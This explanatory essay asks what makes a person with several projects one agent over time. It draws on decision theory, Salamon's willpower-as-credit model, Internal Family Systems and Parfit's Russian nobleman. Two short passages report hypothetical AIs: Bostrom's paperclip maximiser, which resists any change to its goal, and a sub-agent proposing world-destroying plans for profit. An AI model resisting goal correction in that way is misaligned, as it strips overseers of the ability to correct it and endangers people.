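# How a mind's many projects can form one lasting self

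## The question, and what a fixed utility function is

Most people care about several things for their own sake, and those things draw on the same limited time, money and willpower. Marta, for example, makes cheese in a shed behind her house, helps the older people on her street with shopping and forms, and for the last few years has also been writing a history of the local canal. She does none of these as a means to the others. She has 13 free hours a week, about 2,000 euros a year to spare, and on most evenings enough willpower for one demanding thing. Yet she can promise in March to do something in October, or save for four years towards a copper vat and still want it when she has the money. Over ten years she behaves, more or less, as one agent, and the question is what makes her one.

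Philosophers of action ask this question, as do researchers in agent foundations, a field that tries to describe mathematically what an agent is. A *project* is anything a mind pursues over time and cares about at least partly for its own sake. A *part* is a process within a mind that has its own aims. Projects or parts *cohere* when they act as one agent that can hold resources and carry out plans over time. It is an open question whether Marta's cheesemaking is only a project, or whether a part of her mind is pushing to spend more hours on it.

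Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, describes a much simpler agent to compare her with. That agent has a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected number.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave this picture its foundation by deriving utilities from preferences. Their theorem is about preferences among lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known chances. For a utility function to fit an agent's preferences among lotteries, those preferences must satisfy four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out in full.

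Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. Together, these conditions rank all her options from worst to best, with ties allowed. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness, since a person with no view on some comparisons may still be rational.

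Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, she likes some lottery between A and C exactly as much as B. So no outcome is so bad that she would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. People who cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill accept a small chance of death for ten dollars, though they often balk at the idea of such a gamble.

Independence, the most disputed of the four, requires that Marta's preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. If she prefers a day in the shed to a day in the archive, she must also prefer a coin flip between the shed and the dentist to a coin flip between the archive and the dentist.

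Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

where the O's are the possible outcomes of lottery L and the p's their chances. The proof constructs the function. Suppose someone ranks three holidays, with Amsterdam worst, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff best. Give Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1. Now find the lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff that she likes exactly as much as Bangkok, which continuity guarantees to exist. If it has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok gets 3/4. With more outcomes the procedure is the same. Independence then lets us replace each prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent chance of the best outcome, so that every lottery boils down to one number, the total chance of the best outcome,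 and she prefers whichever lottery has more of it.

The endpoints are arbitrary, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. If we had assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would have been 4, and this second function would describe her choices equally well.

### A money pump

The usual defence of transitivity is a *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it started with. Suppose Marta is choosing among three cheese presses. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one coin to swap a press for one she prefers. She starts with press A and ten coins. A dealer offers her C in exchange for A and a coin, and she accepts. Then he offers B for C and a coin, and after that A for B and a coin. She now has seven coins and the press she started with. Two more rounds of trades leave her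 with press A and one coin.

She considered each swap an improvement, yet they left her with a result that she herself considers plainly worse. That is a decent reason to avoid circular preferences, if what she cares about is which press and how many coins she ends up with. Readers discussed this condition in the comments on Anna Salamon's essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*. One of them, who thinks the argument is a good reason to obey the axioms, says he would not pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another straight back, unless he really liked riding in taxis. Steven Byrnes bases an objection on that exception. He argues that the money pump argument applies to someone who cares only about the final outcome, but someone who also cares about what she does along the way can see her losses and carry on without making a mistake.

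### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't describe how a mind works inside. An agent who satisfies the axioms acts as if she maximised expected utility, though she may never have heard of the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents two ways to read the mathematics. We can treat utilities as basic and derive what the agent should prefer, or treat preferences as basic and derive the utilities. On the second reading, a utility function summarises the agent's choices, which could be produced by a single planner or a noisy committee.

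The theorem also assumes one agent with one ranking, which is what needs explaining in Marta's case. Salamon says she knows of no mathematics for how an agent with a fixed utility function could stay one mind and avoid what she calls "mind cancers", in which new goals take over bits of its processor. She also argues that applying the theorem to a real creature brings in unstated assumptions about how well that creature controls itself. A ruler who picks unpopular policies may lose office, and a person who picks a strict diet may lose control of herself, so an agent can't always carry out the options it has on paper. Habryka, another participant in the discussion, replies that most of these complications are compatible with the axioms and that only the challenge to independence conflicts with them. Both can be right, because the axioms may still hold as conditions on preferences without helping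 to explain what keeps the agent who has those preferences together.

The theorem also provides no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's, because the zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who make identical choices among the three holidays, though one finds Cardiff a dream come true and the other finds it the best of a bad lot. This gap matters a good deal if minds have parts. If the cheesemaking part of Marta and the neighbourly part each had its own utility function, something other than the theorem would have to determine how to weigh one part's utilities against the other's.

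### The paperclip maximiser

A *fixed-utility agent* always maximises the expected value of one unchanging utility function. Salamon calls this a "VNM-agent", after the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and defines it as keeping the same function forever unless something interferes with its physical circuitry. That permanence is an additional requirement, because the theorem's axioms constrain preferences only at a single time. An agent could satisfy all four axioms with one utility function on Monday and another on Tuesday.

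The best-known example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *paperclip maximiser*. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He argues that it need not have anything like human motives. Its sole goal could be something completely arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. If a well-meaning team of programmers made such an agent by mistake, he writes, it would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

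Bostrom also explains why the goal would last. An agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time. If it wants X, and turning itself into something that wants Y would make X less likely, then the change is a bad plan by its present standard. The argument is fairly hard to fault for an agent with a clearly identified top goal, and Bostrom limits it to that case. He observes that humans have a "mental ecology of state-dependent competing drives" and often no obvious top goal, perhaps none at all, so the reasoning need not apply to them.

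### Valuing many things is not the difference

It is tempting to conclude that the paperclip maximiser differs from Marta because it wants one thing and she wants several. That is a mistake. A utility function can reward as many things as one likes, and nothing requires them to be selfish. Here is one that rewards two:

u = 3 × good cheeses + 2 × neighbours helped

Suppose each cheese and each visit to a neighbour takes an hour. With 13 free hours, an agent with this function makes 13 cheeses, scores 39 and helps nobody, since an hour of cheese always adds more. This looks monomaniacal, but the cause is only that the function is a straight sum. Replace each quantity with its square root, so that each further cheese or visit counts for less than the one before:

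u = 3 × √cheeses + 2 × √neighbours

Now the best week has 9 cheeses and 4 visits, for a score of 9 + 4 = 13, against about 10.8 for cheese alone. This agent pursues two projects every week, and an observer might take it for a well-rounded person, but it is still a fixed-utility agent.

So the differences must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the rates of exchange. Under the straight sum, two cheeses always make up for exactly three neighbours. Under the square roots, the rate depends on how much of each she already has, but it still follows a rule fixed in advance. One reader of Salamon's essay doubts that people have such a rule, and gives the example of designing a vase. The designer wants it to be light, strong, cheap and beautiful. The traditional method requires her to combine these into one number before she has seen any vase, whereas in practice she learns what she would give up for what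 by handling and comparing finished vases. A defender of fixed utility can answer that she is discovering a rule she had all along, and it is not obvious what observation would settle the question.

It is easier to test whether each part keeps a claim of its own. Suppose Marta learns to make two cheeses an hour. The agent with the square-root utility function recalculates and cuts its time with neighbours from 4 hours to about 2.4. If a neighbourly part of Marta instead held a standing claim to 4 hours, she would keep spending those hours with neighbours until that part agreed to give some up, perhaps in exchange for something. The two arrangements produced the same week before she got faster, and they differ only when circumstances change.

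A utility function could simply award points for honouring the claim, and this is an instance of a general difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost any apparent breach of expected utility theory disappears if the outcomes are described finely enough, but then the theory no longer rules anything out. Some philosophers respond by restricting which distinctions between outcomes may count. Others accept the result and treat the theory as a way to organise a description of someone's desires. That *some* function fits Marta's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that she is a fixed-utility agent. A more informative test is whether a simple function, written down beforehand, would have predicted what she did.

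Marta also learned to care about something new. Before she first walked into the canal archive, her function had no term for canals. Under the straight sum, three hours a week there subtracted nine points and added none. By Bostrom's reasoning, a fixed-utility agent that saw the interest coming would try to prevent it, unless it served cheese or neighbours in some way. Marta let it grow. Decision theorists study agents who become aware of outcomes they had never considered, but much of that work concerns how the agents' probabilities should change, and coming to value canals is different from finding out that they exist.

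### One Saturday, ten years, and the cheese money

Asking what makes Marta one agent raises three questions. The first is what unites her parts at a given moment, so that on a Saturday morning she does one thing. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this problem for agents in general in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They call it subsystem alignment, the problem of being one agent without subsystems that fight it or each other. In their example, an agent that wants to save the world spends much of its time on the subgoal of making money, and creates a sub-agent that cares only about making money. The sub-agent may then propose plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world for more profit.

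What unites an agent over time is a separate question, as the story of Ulysses shows. He would most like to hear the sirens' song unbound and then sail home, but he predicts that once he hears it he will want to stay on their island forever. If he is naive, he sails unbound and never gets home. If he is sophisticated, he works backwards from what he will later want and has the crew tie him to the mast. Defenders of "resolute" choice think an agent should sometimes stick to the original plan, although critics ask what it could mean to choose against one's own preferences. Ulysses knows what he wants at any one time, but what he wants on the open sea conflicts with what he will want within earshot of the island.

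What lets resources pass from one project to another? Suppose Marta sells 300 euros' worth of cheese. If she is a fixed-utility agent, no project owns the money, and she spends each euro wherever it adds the most utility. If her projects or parts have claims of their own, the 300 euros belong to the cheesemaking, and her canal history, which earns nothing, needs some way to get a share, such as a gift, a loan or a common fund. Keeping promises to herself doesn't guarantee that she has one. She could keep every promise for ten years, with her savings in three labelled jars, and still be unable to take money from the cheese jar for her canal research when the archive raises its fees.

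## Anna Salamon's model of willpower as earned credit

Marta keeps her savings in three jars, but her projects also compete for willpower, which may run out in a bad winter. In *Ayn Rand’s model of “living money”; and an upside of burnout*, Salamon (2024) proposes that the conscious, planning part of a mind has to earn willpower from the rest of the mind. She calls this a toy model, "oversimplified", and reports only that a couple of people have found it useful. She published the essay on 16 November 2024, six weeks before her essay on VNM-agents, in which she suggests that minds may have several stable forms.

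### Living money and dead money

The financial half of the model comes from Ayn Rand, a novelist who wrote about heroic industrialists and defended unregulated capitalism. It starts from an imagined economy in which people can get money only by making something others want. They have to find out what that is and how to make it, whether it's tasty bread or a metal that holds train tracks together. Even a vain man who only wants to boss people around in something that looks like a business can't get anyone to work for him, or lend him land or a factory, unless he gives some thought to what they want in return.

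If he has enough savings, he can pay people for a while to bake bread his way, even when it makes no sense to them.

An entrepreneur can use that freedom well. She sees a way to make something valuable that others can't see yet, so they wouldn't join her unless she paid them in advance. She spends her savings on a factory or a research lab, and if she is right, the money comes back and she can do it again. Salamon calls money used this way *living money*. *Dead money* is what an owner spends without taking any interest in how value is created. Her examples of dead money are heirs in Rand's fiction. One inherits a bank and, to "help people", prefers to lend to those who are pitiable and unlikely to repay, until the bank fails and many depositors lose their savings. Another is left a company that does energy research, and brings in "compassionate" reforms that badly damage its chances of designing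 a good power plant.

Salamon's complaint about the banker is that he has stopped checking whether his loans help anyone. This is narrower than a contrast between greed and kindness, which Rand, given her politics, may have partly intended. Living money can also be lost, even by an entrepreneur with a sensible plan, so an observer can't tell from one failed factory whether the money behind it was living or dead. The observer has to watch whether the owner learns anything from the failure.

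Bankruptcy is useful in this economy because it takes resources away from people who have stopped looking at the world, much as science progresses when scientists drop failed hypotheses. Salamon thinks many healthy processes depend on people's active interest in what they don't yet know, and that this interest tends to fade. Researchers end up defending one theory, couples take each other for granted, and businesses that once studied their customers turn into bureaucracies that shut out new information.

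Salamon limits the claim about bankruptcy to the ideal economy. She says it is an important question how far dead money runs out on its own in today's United States, because its owners may be able to get more of it by capturing regulators, without creating anything. The same doubt applies to minds, since someone might, for example, get himself to his desk for years out of fear of his father without the work ever giving him anything he values.

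### How the planner earns and loses credit

In Salamon's model, a mind has a bottom-up process, which young children and animals also have. It gets you to go for a walk when you are restless, eat when you are hungry, and drift towards conversations and games that help you make sense of things. It does a lot of good by itself. A human mind also has a conscious planner, which thinks in words. The planner can sometimes foresee that a step that feels stupid now will later bring benefits that the bottom-up process can feel.

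But the planner needs the rest of the mind to go along with the step, so it spends *credit*, the trust it has built up there. In Salamon's example, the planner drags you to several disappointing first dates, and each one uses up some willpower. If you eventually find a good long-term romance, the planner gets back more than it spent, and it meets less resistance the next time it proposes something unpleasant. A planner whose schemes nourish the rest of the mind on average ends up with a large budget, while a deluded or uncaring one usually runs out of credit.

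With *living willpower*, the planner spends willpower as a bet, knowing that the bet may fail and that its credit is limited. With *dead willpower*, the planner has forgotten where its credit came from and picks actions because they are "good" in some sense that nothing in the person's life ever tests.

Here is a year of such bets for Marta. The numbers are an illustration; Salamon gives none.

| What the planner proposes | Credit spent | Credit returned | Balance |
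|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | | | 10 |
| Scrub and refit the cheese shed over several cold evenings | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Prepare a stall for a regional fair, where nobody buys | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Take a bookkeeping course, because a serious person has a certificate | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Take the second term of the course | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk along the canal on a free evening | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The stall lost as much credit as a bad bet can, but it could still count as living willpower if Marta expected customers, saw that none came and changed her plans. The second term of bookkeeping is harder to defend because she signed up after seeing the result of the first. By December the planner can still make excellent plans for the canal history, but she will sit in front of the television instead. The walk uses no credit because she wants to go.

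At that zero, which Salamon calls *burnout*, the planner can no longer get the visceral side of the mind to follow its suggestions. A person can burn out through a run of bad bets that she tried to make well, or by making many bets while forgetting that they were bets. Salamon says that when she is running on dead willpower, she often notices a "tiny note of discord", a slight tug suggesting that she isn't looking at something. She also finds that it comes with a desire to stay distracted, and that people living this way seem more likely to rely on an ideology to decide what they need to do. She admits that all of this is anecdotal and comes from few people.

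The "upside" in Salamon's title is that a person with no credit can learn a good deal. She can do almost nothing except what she wants to do from the bottom up, so she can see more easily what that is. She can also watch which uses of her remaining willpower quickly produce more of it. In the table, Marta learns in December that a walk by the canal restores some of hers. The upside is modest, and someone who can no longer do her job may suffer terribly in the process.

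The comparison with money suggests that a planner can choose well and still run out of credit, just as a sound firm can run out of cash because its costs come before its income. Suppose a planner has 10 units of credit and can make bets of 1 unit, each with a one-in-ten chance of returning 20. Each bet gains a unit on average, but the chance that the first ten all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and then the planner has no credit left. An entrepreneur in that position can borrow, but Salamon's toy model has no bank. Perhaps friends lend the planner credit, or a teacher does by insisting that the project is worth another month.

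### The squirrel, and the question of sugar

When a reader asked what the model was good for, Salamon compared the way an "ego with willpower" keeps itself going to the way a squirrel does. A squirrel uses the energy from acorns to build up fat and to learn where acorns are, so that it can gather more of them. The ego spends its reputation with the visceral processes on actions, and it earns more by learning what nourishes those processes and by predicting well.

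This is quite different from a fixed-utility agent. You can explain what makes the squirrel the same squirrel from spring to autumn by describing a cycle that keeps itself supplied, without mentioning any constant goal. The ego in the model could likewise change nearly all its aims over ten years and still persist, as long as it didn't run out of credit. The model also suggests that when Marta can't carry out an option she has on paper, her planner may lack the credit for it.

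A planner may be able to fool the visceral processes. For example, one that proposed cake every afternoon would please them, because sugar is pleasant. Salamon guards against this by requiring that the planner's choices nourish the bottom-up processes *in the long run*. But in her model the visceral processes themselves give the credit, and it's unclear how well they judge the long run. If they reward whatever feels good this week, credit will go to planners that offer short-term pleasure.

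### Readers' objections

The reader who prompted the squirrel was highly sceptical of any metaphor from Rand. Salamon replied that she wanted the models to stand on their own, and had mentioned Rand only because people should be credited for their ideas. In her experience, many people think that willpower arrives by magic, or perhaps from food and sleep, and that they should spend it on whatever is virtuous according to some abstract system. She argues against this belief because she thinks it leaves people with less capacity than they could have. She advises people who can't motivate themselves to take an interest in which actions produce something they can feel to be good. She agrees that food, sleep, exercise, sunlight and friends matter too.

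The same reader had a more serious objection to the idea of willpower itself. During depression, getting out of bed had taken enormous effort. At other times the reader had worked 60-hour weeks writing code, partly because of deadlines and partly from losing track of time. The reader also regularly unpacked the groceries and realized that the one important item was missing. For decades the reader had blamed such things on weak character and felt very guilty about them. Then the reader was diagnosed with ADHD, a disorder of attention, which the reader's son also had.

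I think of nothing in the credit model that would explain the groceries.

Forgetting the milk doesn't fit the model, because no bet went wrong and the visceral processes didn't refuse to buy it. Someone applying the model would look for a history of bad plans, but the cause is a feature of the reader's brain. The habits that helped the reader are paying every bill automatically, setting timers all day, and always taking the morning pills before brushing, so that clean teeth mean the pills have been taken. These habits reduce the need for willpower, and they would work just as well for a planner with no credit.

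Other readers accepted the model and tried to use it. One proposed stating a prediction before each use of willpower. If you expect a plan to work nine times in ten, and your record shows that you are usually right about such things, you should feel little resistance. The same reader noted that some plans with a one-in-ten chance are well worth trying, and suggested betting on something likelier in those cases, for instance that a new company will either make money or make a good story. The model also seems to imply that trying hard wastes credit when a boss will predictably overrule you. For that case, the reader suggested betting only on what you control, such as getting the code to work before the boss throws it away.

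### The ego-depletion experiments

Psychologists have tested willpower in large experiments, but they tested a different idea from Salamon's. In *Ego Depletion* (1998), Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. They put chocolate and radishes in front of hungry students and allowed some of them to eat only the radishes. These students then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who had eaten the chocolate kept trying for about 19.

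Many smaller studies seemed to agree, and then groups of laboratories repeated the test together. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) pooled results from 23 laboratories and more than 2,100 participants. Half did a tiring version of a letter-spotting task and half did an easy version, and then everyone did a second task that required self-control. The groups differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) used 36 laboratories and about 3,500 participants and found a difference of 0.06, also too small to distinguish from zero. A third collaboration, led by Junhua Dang, did find an effect of about 0.10 across 12 laboratories. If using self-control does wear people out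 for the next task, the effect in these experiments was very small.

That is evidence against the picture of willpower as a fuel tank, but it is weak evidence for or against Salamon's model. The participants did a dull task because an experimenter asked them to, and a few minutes later they did another. None had chosen the first task as a bet, and nobody waited to see whether it would improve their lives. A planner with good or even middling credit should be able to get through both tasks, since the session lasts less than an hour.

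An experiment on credit would have to last for months. Researchers could help some people, picked at random, to succeed early in a project of their own, and then ask everyone to start something unrelated and unpleasant. The model predicts that the first group would stick at it for longer. The much older idea of self-efficacy predicts the same, because it holds that people persist after a success when they come to expect more success. The two predictions differ when someone reaches a goal and gets no satisfaction from it. Suppose Marta passes the bookkeeping exam with distinction and feels nothing. Her confidence in her abilities should rise, but on Salamon's model her planner has wasted two terms' worth of credit.

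### Internal Family Systems

*Internal Family Systems*, or IFS, a form of psychotherapy, also treats self-control as a matter of trust within the mind. The family therapist Richard Schwartz developed it in the 1980s, after clients described parts of themselves that argued and formed alliances much as family members do. In IFS, some parts, the "exiles", carry painful memories. "Managers" arrange a person's life so that nothing touches those memories, for example by making her work constantly or avoid criticism. When the pain breaks through anyway, "firefighters" respond with drink, rage or a television binge. Schwartz holds that everyone also has a calm, curious and compassionate *Self* that can lead the parts once they trust it.

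In a session, the therapist tries to build that trust. He asks the client to focus on one part, perhaps the one that keeps her at work until midnight, and asks how she feels towards it. If she says she hates it, the therapist takes this as the view of another part and asks that part to step back. When she can be curious about the overworking part, she asks what it fears would happen if it stopped. She turns to the exile it protects only if it gives permission.

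Salamon's planner resembles the Self in IFS in that both lead by consent. But the planner has to earn its position and can lose it, while the Self is there from the start, undamaged, and therapy only clears the way for it. IFS also describes the parts being led in much more detail. In Salamon's essay the bottom-up process mostly wants nourishment, whereas a manager in IFS may block even a very nourishing plan because it expects a disaster. If that is right, some people who look burnt out are stopped by fear, even though their planners have good records.

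In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019), Kaj Sotala tries to explain the managers and other parts described by Internal Family Systems (IFS) with simple mechanisms rather than little people in the head. He imagines a robot that has to avoid catastrophes. It records what its surroundings were like before past disasters, steers away from anything similar, and takes crude emergency action if a disaster seems to have begun. The records behave like what IFS calls exiles, the steering like managers, and the emergency action like firefighters. On this reading, the Self is roughly how the system works when none of its alarms is going off. Sotala shows that ordinary learning could produce something like IFS parts, but this doesn't establish that it does so in people.

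Clinical trials can't settle that either, though they give some evidence on whether the therapy helps. Shadick, Sowell and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to nine months of IFS or to a group that received educational material by post. After treatment, the IFS group did better on overall pain and physical function. A year later, its members still reported less joint pain, fewer depressive symptoms and more self-compassion, but there was no lasting benefit for anxiety or disease activity. Since the comparison group received only mailed material, the difference could come from nine months of a therapist's attention. Haddock, Weiler and colleagues (2017) made a stricter comparison, between IFS and an established talking therapy, in 37 college women with depression. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them, but a trial that small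 could easily miss one. A sympathetic reader can conclude that IFS probably helps some people, but not that they have exiles or that trust in a Self made them better.

### One account or many

Salamon still uses her model and brings it up in conversation about once a week, though she is dissatisfied with it and has called it "useful but incorrect somehow or leaving something out". A reader who had gone through something like burnout found that it explained a lot but also felt that something was missing.

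She answered that the model doesn't explain why the pieces of the inner economy sometimes cohere into a "me" or a "this project" that can hold money and choosing-power as a whole. It also doesn't explain what caring is, a long-standing question in philosophy, or how some kinds of caring unite a person for years in the service of something outside themselves.

Marta's ledger shows why the first omission matters. It has a single balance, so she could use the credit she earned making cheese for the fair and the course, as if the cheesemaking had no separate claim to it. This pooling needs explaining. If each project had its own account, a very good year of cheesemaking would leave her no more ready to spend an evening on the canal history.

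Salamon has since sketched a version of the model with many accounts. She helps to run the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches workshops on clearer thinking. In a footnote to *More details on CFAR's new workshops* (2025), she imagines the mind as an economy of tiny "mindlets". These gradually learn to form "businesses" that handle particular goals, first something like moving a hand, then moving it towards a rattle. Most of a person's skills belong to the businesses rather than to single mindlets. Each business can go bankrupt, and it stays solvent by seeing that it has done something difficult and worthwhile, or by hearing so from someone else.

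CFAR built part of its November 2025 workshop on this idea. About 25 people came for four and a half days. Along with older classes on planning and prediction, the workshop had a new thread on "who-ness", the organisers' word for pride, spark or authorship. They say they have no technical definition of it, so they point to familiar experiences, such as the energy people get when someone notices a telling detail in a project they worked hard on. John Salvatier taught a class on pride.

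One of their examples is a game of Go. By the middle of the game, a player has linked hopes and worries, such as whether her opponent can make trouble in one corner and whether her last stone was a waste. These form a mental context with its own mood and tempo, which helps her notice where her attention should go next. If a phone call ends the game for good, the context breaks up before she can bring what she learned back into the rest of her life. Such a context can last an afternoon, as with cooking a stew, or decades, as with a friendship. This fits the business picture fairly well and suggests what a project might be made of while a person is busy with it, but it still doesn't explain how credit moves from the Go business to the stew business.

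CFAR has also dropped Internal Double Crux, an exercise in which a person lets two conflicting sides of herself take turns making their case. It stopped teaching the exercise shortly before it paused its workshops in 2020, and Salamon now thinks the exercise often harms the growth of an intact who-ness. Her view is in tension with IFS, which treats people by having them talk to their parts. CFAR's teachers had a similar worry at a smaller trial workshop in June 2025. They spoke of people as "organic wholes" and wanted to avoid trampling on that wholeness with their techniques.

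The workshops add little evidence for the model. After the November workshop, CFAR asked participants who they had been while they were there and how this differed from their ordinary lives, and got coherent answers. But the participants had just spent days hearing about who-ness, and most people could answer a similar question about a good holiday. A commenter on the announcement wondered why CFAR doesn't also use other formats, such as clearly measurable experiments. Salamon replied that workshops suit her aim of creating a social setting where people practise thinking together, and that she wished she could explain better why that matters.

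### Tiffany Aching's many projects

Salamon has been trying to write an essay on pride to fill the gap in the willpower model. She spent several weeks on it over some months but couldn't make it coherent, and she posted the opening as a comment under the original essay between November 2024 and March 2026. Her later posts, including *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist*, are about other subjects, so what follows is a sketch.

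Salamon's example of someone who is "definitely not a fanatic" is Tiffany Aching, the young heroine of Terry Pratchett's *The Wee Free Men*, who looks after the dairy on her parents' farm and wants to be a witch. Tiffany has many middling-sized projects, and would say that she cares about each for its own sake. She wants to make this particular cheese well, find out why one of the villagers is acting strangely this week, defend someone the village treated unfairly, bury a dead cat, and fix a chest of drawers that has a mouldy corner and drawers that stick. She also wants to remember what made her grandmother someone to be proud of, and to make sure the villagers remember too.

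Salamon thinks each project makes some part of the world better. To do it properly, Tiffany has to listen to that part of the world and find out what "better" means there. The project also connects her to her surroundings and gives her an anchor outside herself, which helps her remember who she is and what she cares about.

Tiffany's listening separates her from a paperclip maximiser more sharply than the number of her projects does. A paperclip maximiser would also have to study the world, and would become a great expert on steel, but nothing it learned about steel could change its idea of a good outcome. Tiffany starts on the chest of drawers without fully knowing what a good one is, and learns some of that from the wood. Salamon says she wants a model of minds in which Tiffany is a normal, expected case and a paperclip maximiser isn't, but she hasn't developed one yet.

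The anchor is the most promising suggestion for explaining how a self lasts. In the willpower essay, what holds a person together is inside her, in the dealings between planner and viscera. With the anchor, some of what holds Tiffany together is outside her, on the farm. The cheese will need turning in the morning, and the villagers will ask about her grandmother, whether or not Tiffany woke up feeling like the same girl. That could explain how she resumes on Tuesday the work she left on Monday. The anchor is less help in explaining how she divides scarce resources among her projects. If she has one free evening, and both the mouldy chest and the wronged villager need her, her two anchors pull in different directions, and the draft stops before Salamon addresses that conflict.

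## Parfit's Russian nobleman and philosophers' accounts of a lasting self

Tiffany has to divide one evening between a mouldy chest and a wronged villager. Her problem gets harder when years separate the two claims, since a person can commit money to a project and stop caring about it before the money comes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. The young man is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will transfer the land automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband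 is "only his corrupted later self". She promises, but in middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document.

Parfit doesn't say exactly when the nobleman loses his ideals. If he inherits while he is still a socialist, the peasants already have the land when he changes his mind, and the older man wants to take it back. If he loses his ideals before he inherits, the document gives away land that he already wants to keep when it becomes his. That makes the case harder, because the young socialist never owned the land he gave away.

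### Parfit's degrees of connection

Parfit uses what he calls the Reductionist view to answer what makes the older man the same agent as the younger and what his wife should do. On this view, a person's existence over time consists in physical and psychological connections, with no soul or other deep fact underneath. The direct psychological connections include memories, intentions that the person later carries out, and beliefs and desires that persist. Connectedness is *strong* when the number of direct connections is at least half the number that hold from one day to the next in nearly everyone's life. *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Such a chain links the young socialist to the older landowner, but there may be few direct connections between them.

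From this Parfit argues roughly as follows:

1. Being the same person over time consists in such connections and nothing deeper.
2. Psychological connections hold to different degrees, and they weaken as a person changes.
3. The strength of a commitment plausibly depends on the degree of connection.
4. So a great change may weaken a person's own old promises, and it may mean that a promise someone once made to him is owed to his earlier self alone.

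Some people would conclude from this that past commitments never bind anyone. Parfit thinks that view and its denial are both defensible. He makes a similar claim about punishment. If a man of ninety who deservedly won the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty, Parfit thinks the man may not deserve punishment now.

The wife's difficulty is that a person who receives a promise can normally waive it. Similarly, if a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order, and then orders them to retreat, they should retreat. The exception is when the person's judgement is clouded. A friend who has promised never to give you cigarettes can refuse when you beg, and Ulysses' crew can leave him tied to the mast. But the middle-aged Russian's head is clear. If he can't release his wife, it must be because, in some sense, she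 didn't make the promise to him. Parfit thinks she might plausibly believe this. She loved and married the young man, and would feel that breaking the promise betrayed him, much as she might feel about breaking a promise to a dead friend to help his children.

One objection is that anyone could escape a debt by claiming to be a new self. Parfit admits that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins, but says that a man who blames this morning's bank robbery on his past self is plainly insincere. The nobleman's wife sincerely finds that talk of two selves describes her husband better, as a historian may divide Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union. But such divisions can also be convenient for a debtor. In 1918 the Soviet government repudiated the tsar's foreign debts, and the bondholders didn't accept that their borrower no longer existed.

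### Can the young man bind the older one?

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) takes Parfit to be commending the wife, which is a little stronger than what Parfit wrote, and then asks what has happened to her in the about twenty years since her promise. If her husband has become a new self in that time, she may have too, and then the woman who made the promise is also gone. Beck shows that this reasoning leads to an absurd result. Marriage vows end with the death of a spouse, so if the young man has in effect died, she is his widow, and a widow can't give the wife's consent that the document requires.

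Beck's point about partial connection is harder to dismiss. The husband has lost his socialism, but he still has many of his memories and character traits, and probably some of his other projects. The wife made her promise to the whole young man, not only to the socialist in him. So if she still has some obligation to keep it, he still has some right to release her. Beck says nobody can tell whether the obligation and the right cancel out. Parfit could accept that result, since he believes connection comes in degrees, but it leaves the wife without clear advice.

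Beck also objects to the deed. Parfit grants some force to the idea that a person can bind only his present self. If that holds as a principle, the young man can't sign away an inheritance that will belong to a later self.

The worry is that the young man is dominating the older one. In political philosophy, to dominate someone is to hold power over his choices that he has no effective way to check. The older man is sane, he dislikes the arrangement, and he can't end it. If a stranger had arranged for his wife to ignore his wishes about his own estate, most people would object on his behalf. The young man wants his wife to keep her promise because he thinks his later self will be somebody else, but the more he insists on this, the more he resembles that stranger, and the weaker his right to ask for the promise becomes.

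Defenders of binding can answer that every promise limits what a person can do later. *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People* (2018), a law review article, accepts this, but also holds that we construct our own agency partly by treating promises as binding. Someone who has promised to pick up a friend can't spend the afternoon reading, even if she later decides that this would be better. If every such loss counted as domination, Marta couldn't promise anything in March for October without dominating her later self.

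That answer works better for a commitment that lasts an afternoon than for one that gives away an estate. Another reply is that the deed let the older man challenge the decision by arguing with his wife, but her promise took this away. The young man could have asked her to refuse unless the older man offered reasons that might have persuaded him at twenty-five. This would have protected the peasants from his greed while still letting him act on what he had learned.

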